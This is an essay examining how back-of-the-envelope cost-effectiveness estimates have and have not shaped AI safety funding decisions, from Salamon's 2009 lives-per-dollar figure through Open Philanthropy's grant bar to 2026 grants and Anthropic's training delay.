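In 2009 Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of highly advanced AI, gave a conference talk praising back-of-the-envelope calculations. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she put the risk from AI at 7%, with about 7 billion lives at stake, and urged people to fund AI research and the institute. A reader commenting on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) quoted her result, which was about eight lives per dollar.

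A 7% chance of losing 7 billion lives is an expected loss of 490 million lives. At the claimed rate of eight lives per dollar, $61 million would prevent all of it. Funders have since spent many times that amount on AI safety, and few people think the risk has gone. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the first dollars in a tiny field can do much more than the average dollar, but anyone using it should have had to explain this implication.

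Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much and to redo it more carefully if the stakes were high. She also said that the bargain seemed robust, and that a slower transition to advanced AI might make it only about ten times worse. Years later, she had lowered her estimate of what a donation achieves but still thought it was high, and she no longer called any particular calculation robust.

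In response to the 2011 appeal, which aimed to raise $250,000 including matching funds, one reader promised to give to the institute if the claim of eight lives per dollar was true. Nobody recorded whether that reader gave. Another reader thought that a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong, which is an informal version of shrinkage.

A similar estimate shows why the second reader was right to be careful. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumed a 10% risk from AI, and assumed that 100 good papers costing $100,000 each would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously. Dividing the averted risk by the cost gives:

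0.10 × 0.30 / (100 × $100,000) = 3 in a billion per dollar

With 7 billion people alive, that is 21 lives per dollar, but the essay reports a little over two. Its author distrusted the model because the answer was so large, yet an arithmetic error had made it ten times too small. The formula also assumes that persuading 30% of researchers removes 30% of the risk, which is a much bigger weakness than the arithmetic error.

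GiveWell faced a more formal decision, because its readers kept asking it to evaluate the institute. In June 2010 GiveWell had already published the view that AI posed enormous risks but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) then explained at length why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it:

- He doubted the institute's plan to work out a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligent AI. Even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for such a goal, he thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90%.
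- He thought the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would display options for people to consider, as mapping software does, and would not act by itself.
- He saw several features of ineffective organisations and no specific evidence that the staff suited the task.
- He rejected the argument that the stakes justify a donation even if the chance of success is infinitesimal, and noted that prominent people at the institute seemed to reject it too.

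Karnofsky judged the institute on its arguments and management, not on a cost per life. His one prominent number, the 90%, was based on an intuition for which he admitted he had no tight argument. There is no sign that Salamon's figure influenced GiveWell.

According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the essay became the most upvoted article ever published on LessWrong, a forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted many of the complaints about its past competence, but the institute had begun improving before the essay appeared. In his reply under the essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that the improvements had sped up after September 2011, when he and a new development director joined. He credited other improvements, such as tighter control of the bank accounts, to someone the institute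 had hired in 2009.

Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute, added that it lasted long enough to take a chance on Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it. If so, donors might have prevented the improvements Karnofsky wanted if they had followed his advice to withhold money a few years earlier.

Hindsight supports Karnofsky's refusal to rely on an extreme estimate, but not all of his reasons. He had guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not being concerned, and that the distinction between tools and agents might be one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) included the risks of advanced AI among the subjects he had been wrong about. He attributed the change to several things, including getting to know AI researchers better, but not to a new calculation. Open Philanthropy later gave a grant to the same institute, by then called the Machine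 Intelligence Research Institute, and saw a strong chance of renewing it.

### The last dollar

Open Philanthropy expected to give away billions of dollars and had to decide how much to reserve for reducing existential risk and how much to spend on people and animals alive today. In the 2021 podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (80,000 Hours), Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described one of the estimates it made for this decision.

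If returns diminish, the last dollar a funder spends will do the least good. Spending a dollar now means not having it to spend last, so the funder should make every grant that does more good per dollar than that last dollar would, and save the rest. For global poverty, Open Philanthropy had a natural lower bound in cash transfers to extremely poor people, which could absorb all its money without returns falling much. Cotra looked for a way to reduce existential risk that could absorb a similar amount of money. She chose research to speed up the development of vaccines and antivirals for new pathogens, because biotechnology is expensive and many scientists already work in it.

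Cotra's estimate assumed that people would eventually learn to respond quickly to any new pathogen, and that money could only bring that date forward. To illustrate with invented numbers, if pandemics pose 2 basis points of existential risk a year and a rapid response would halve that, gaining this ability a year sooner removes 1 basis point. Her actual result was about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. She considered this good value because $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output.

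The estimate did not necessarily change Open Philanthropy's near-term spending plans, which were limited at the time by a shortage of suitable grantees, not by the value of its last dollar. The estimate was meant to reduce uncertainty about whether the budget for existential risk could use all the money well if it received all of it. Staff were much more confident that the budget for people and animals alive today could do so.

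The estimate alone could not determine how to divide the money. Reducing the risk by one basis point would save an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive, so $20 billion per basis point is $25,000 per life. GiveWell's recommended charities could save a life for roughly $5,000. A funder would therefore choose those charities over the pandemic research if they counted only people alive today, but would choose the research if they gave much weight to future generations.

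Cotra also said that Open Philanthropy was moving towards 10 or 20 smaller budgets. Staff would calculate the value per dollar of each, then argue at length about everything else. Vaccine manufacturing did better in that argument than paying untested people to train for AI safety research, because it offers quick feedback and established experts. Staff became more comfortable with the training grants when the calculation clearly favoured them, so a high estimate could partly make up for weak feedback.

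A simple probability seems to have had more influence than the cost-effectiveness estimate. In 2016 Karnofsky, relying on technical advisers, judged that there was at least a reasonable case for a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra said in the 80,000 Hours interview that this was an important part of the argument for making AI a focus area and giving it senior staff's attention. Her own forecast, made to help divide the budget, put the chance of transformative AI at 12–15% by 2036, with a median date of 2055. Recent progress makes these dates look late, but the decision to fund AI safety early looks good because it required only that the probability was too high to ignore.

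### What a basis point should cost

In late 2021, other people who thought about existential risk suggested spending limits far below $20 billion for each basis point of risk reduced. One researcher was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was robust, and up to about $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion, the researcher leaned slightly against funding but still favoured further research and seed money. A funder with a similar outlook thought $1 billion was reasonable.

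Economists usually ask instead how much people should be willing to pay for safety. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, and avoiding a risk of one basis point (0.01%) is worth $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for about 340 million Americans.

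| Basis for the figure | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|
| Eight lives per dollar, with 7 billion people alive | $87,500 |
| A guess that grants for the long-term future are 10 to 100 times as good as global health grants | $34–340 million |
| One researcher's bar for robust estimates | About $100 million |
| One funder's rough guess | About $1 billion |
| $5,000 per life, with 7 billion people alive | $3.5 billion |
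| Cotra's pandemic research | $20 billion |
| Jones's value of life, for the United States only | $340 billion |

These figures differ by a factor of almost four million, but they don't all measure the same thing. The last one is an estimate of what safety is worth to the people it protects, while a funding bar depends on what else the money could buy. If a funder can spend its whole budget on projects that cost $50 million per basis point, it should reject one that costs $500 million per basis point, even though a basis point may be worth billions. The bar should get stricter as the number of good projects grows, and it should loosen when new donors add money.

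Even the lower figures are poorly supported. The researcher who proposed $100 million later called the number off the cuff and worried that others would base large decisions on it. Several people reached similar numbers, but their agreement is weak evidence because some had worked backwards from the money available or from an existing guess about cost-effectiveness.

Most of these bars lead to the same decision on agendas A and B, whose inputs are hypothetical. The correction leaves A's estimate at $20 million per basis point and raises B's from $4.2 million to about $15 million. Both agendas clear a bar of $100 million with or without the correction, so a funder with enough money would fund both. At a bar of $10 million, only B would qualify on the uncorrected estimates, and neither would on the corrected ones. The choice between A and B matters mainly to a funder that has too little money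 for both or a much stricter bar than most in the table.

### Open Philanthropy's new bar

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed a major source of grants for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's own capital had also fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and more projects were seeking money. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community while it worked out how much stricter to be. Until then it had no precise bar, only general guidance on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

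The pause ended within about two months. Karnofsky and his colleagues set the new bar in three steps:

1. They ranked nearly all the grants that these programmes had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from funders connected to FTX. If they could have made only one of two grants, the one they would have chosen ranked higher. They used rough estimates of impact and grantmakers' intuitions, and sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next.
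2. They estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that this work would receive 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's total funding.
3. They sorted the ranked grants into tiers and calculated what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They then agreed, relying heavily on intuition, to fund tier 4 and above, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

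About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own spending in those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have met the new bar. The remaining 45% had not necessarily been spent on bad grants, since the bar was now much higher.

A funder can make a ranking like this without estimating anything in basis points. In an invented example, a funder ranks B's first $4 million highest, then A's first $2 million, then B's next $4 million and finally A's next $3 million. A budget of $10 million pays for the first three items, and $6 million pays for only the first two. The funder has to decide which item in each pair is better, but not by how much, and mistakes matter only if they move an item across the budget cutoff.

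Karnofsky agreed that estimating the value per dollar of every grant, present and future, would be better in theory. He had tried this and seen others try, but had never trusted or understood the results enough to prefer them to his informal conclusions. He thought the formal approach might work, but that doing it well would take much more staff time, which would be better spent finding and evaluating grants.

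This is the clearest documented case of numbers and judgement setting a policy together. The spending calculation limited the budget, the ranking determined what fitted within it, and grant investigators received guidance based on both. Outsiders cannot tell how much the rough impact estimates contributed to the ranking. Readers asked for the full list, noting that GiveWell is open about its bar and invites criticism. Some grantees volunteered to have their own tiers published. Others objected that people would misinterpret the tiers, and one suggested allowing for an error of one tier either way, because the staff had compiled the list quickly for one purpose.

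With hindsight, the budget arithmetic may be the weakest part of the exercise. A funder that spends evenly over 20 years uses 5% of its starting capital a year, before investment returns, and Open Philanthropy could have doubled its spending before reaching that pace. Only months earlier, Cook and Corlouer had used a model to recommend that a funder with a median AGI date of 2030 spend at least 25% a year. Many people now expect transformative AI around then, so Open Philanthropy was probably too frugal in early 2023. However, it still has the money it kept, and it could have spent more only if its staff had found enough good grants. Nobody has published a list of what it turned down, so readers can't judge how much harm its frugality did.

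### The first grant to MATS

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first group had five fellows, and the project had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 people. It admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter, disclosed that his wife works at MATS.

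The letter mentions no estimate behind the grant, and Berger recalls that such funding felt highly speculative. Whether a model could have justified the grant depends on how many years ahead it covered. If the grant had paid for a single group of five, and one of them had become a safety researcher who would otherwise have done something else, it would have bought one researcher for $250,000. Alexander's survey implied in 2024 that an extra researcher was worth about $125,000 to a good grantmaker. By that measure, the first group alone would have returned half the grant's cost.

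A second branch could make up the difference. Suppose that, if the project grew into a large programme, its researchers would be worth $20 million more than the programme's later costs. Allow the first grant a quarter of the credit, because someone else might have started a similar programme. Success would then be worth $5 million to the first funder, and the grant would break even if the chance of success was:

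($250,000 − $125,000) / $5,000,000 = 2.5%

Every number here is assumed except the grant's size and the survey figure. A funder would have approved the grant if they thought the project had a 5% chance of growing this much and rejected it if they thought the chance was 1%, but few people could have distinguished those probabilities in 2019. A model would have had to include the possibility of growth to capture most of the grant's value, and its result would then have depended almost entirely on a guess about that growth.

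The model could still have clarified what the grantmaker was betting on, by shifting attention from the five fellows to the organisers and whether they wanted to run something larger. It would also have shown that the funder could afford many failures, because on these figures one success among 40 such grants covers the shortfall on all of them.

The outcome supports the grant, but it is weak evidence for approving speculative grants without a model. Berger chose MATS, along with successes in housing policy and animal welfare, to illustrate how early grants can succeed. To estimate the success rate, a reader would need to know how many other student projects received similar sums and what became of them. The grants were well worth their cost if one in ten projects grew like MATS, but if only one in 200 did, the value of MATS would not have covered the cost of the rest under these assumptions.

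### Fast decisions in 2026

By 2026 the same funder, Coefficient Giving, was making much larger grants. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the second grant 12 days after the first conversation. It announced both grants without cost-effectiveness estimates, although its staff may have made some privately.

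The organisation chose to make grants quickly. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The organisation expects transformative AI sooner than it used to, and argues that funding grantees now lets them start hiring and planning, and that more money later can't make up for the lost time. Its plans also changed quickly. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September the organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion.

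A quick estimate would probably not have stopped either grant. If a funder will pay up to $100 million per basis point of risk removed, Resolution would have to remove 1.6 basis points to justify $160 million, which is 1/625 of the total risk if that risk is 10%. The mathematics institute would have to remove 0.1 basis points, or 1/10,000 of the total. Optimistic and sceptical grantmakers could easily disagree about whether either grant would achieve this.

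An estimate would have been more useful for deciding the size of the larger grant. It could have helped show whether the second $80 million would do as much good as the first and, if not, whether it would do more at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory for which grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years. Suppose a day's work had a 2% chance of showing that half of Resolution's grant could do 20% more good elsewhere. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.20 × $80 million = $320,000. At the 2025 rate of about $23,000 of grants per investigator-hour, eight hours of work displace $184,000 of grants, so the estimate is worth making. Under the same assumptions, an estimate for the $10 million grant would gain only $20,000, less than the value of the grants displaced by one hour of work.

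Delay has a separate cost, which depends on how much time passes rather than how many hours the investigators work. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, as the Center for AI Safety assumed, a week's delay costs about $43,000 on a $10 million grant and about $690,000 on a $160 million grant. Taking three months over the Tsimerman grant instead of 12 days would have cost about $470,000. To justify that, the longer investigation would have had to raise the grant's expected value by about 5%. If there were also a 10% chance that Tsimerman would lose interest during the wait, the delay would have cost roughly another $1 million.

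These figures favour a fast decision on the smaller grant, especially since it was only the first payment and Coefficient Giving can look at early results before adding to it. They are not a reason to skip an estimate, because an hour's calculation need not delay a grant. Someone can do it while lawyers draft the agreement or the investigator waits for a reference.

Berger's letter gives a more fundamental reason to rely less on marginal estimates. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise the good done by the next dollar in each area, but he writes that many of its best grants were far above the bar and existed only because staff had recruited a founder or helped build the organisation. Staff would never have found those grants by calculating the value of funding existing applicants. He also thinks the older approach has the advantage that a funder with a bar can support good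 work outside its own strategy. A funder that trusts its own vision too much may start treating grantees as subcontractors.

That is a good argument for spending more time creating options, but it doesn't help a grantmaker choose which organisation to create. Someone with a month to recruit a founder for either agenda A or agenda B still has to compare the two, and a mistake can waste years of other people's work. It is too early to judge either of the 2026 grants by its results.

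### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December by the AI Futures Project's forecasters, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

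The estimate came after Anthropic announced the delay, so it can't have influenced that decision. It could still influence whether Anthropic extends the delay and whether other companies copy it. Someone might conclude from the figure that the delay achieved almost nothing, since six weeks of waiting gained only two or three days.

Anthropic's stated purpose, however, was to make the next model safer, and a change in when dangerous AI arrives doesn't measure that. That conclusion would be right if the purpose had been to postpone dangerous AI, because a delay at one company has a limited effect while its smaller experiments and its competitors' work go on. Six weeks of security work could make a model's weights much harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day, but if the work failed, the only benefit would be the two or three days of delay.

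Both benefits can be expressed in basis points of risk. Suppose, as in an earlier hypothetical example, that each month of additional preparation removes 5 basis points. A postponement of two and a half days then removes about 0.4. Suppose also that the next model would otherwise have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 20 basis points. The safety work would match the postponement if it removed only 2% of that risk. These inputs are invented, but they show that the unmeasured benefit could easily be larger.

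A full estimate would also include the costs, such as lost revenue and the possibility that a less careful competitor gains ground, and the chance that the delay persuades other companies to slow down. Even a small chance of a large effect on other companies could make the average postponement much longer than the median of two or three days. Anthropic's other measures, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models and a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for capabilities research, need separate estimates.

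The value of the delay depends mostly on what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. The company could make that easier to judge by listing publicly the security and alignment problems it meant to fix and, when training starts, reporting which ones it fixed.

### The undocumented case

There seems to be no public record of a funder switching from one technical AI safety agenda to another because of a published estimate. The closest candidate is Open Philanthropy's ranking of past grants, in which rough estimates may have moved some technical grants above others, but the estimates and the ranking are private. Cotra's estimate was about broad budgets, and Salamon's was about whether to fund the field at all.

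This gap is only weak evidence that estimates don't matter. Grantmakers have little reason to announce that a calculation changed their decision, particularly if the rejected applicant would recognise the project. Funders with growing budgets can also fund every agenda that meets their standard, so they rarely have to choose one over another. And some grantmakers may use estimates earlier, when they decide not to invite a proposal.

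A funder could find out with little effort how often its estimates change its decisions. Before any calculation, the grantmaker would write down which agenda they prefer and how much they would give it, then record both again afterward. After 50 grants, the funder would know how many decisions had changed and by how much. A few years later, it could check whether the grants that followed the calculation had met more of their milestones than those that followed the first impression.
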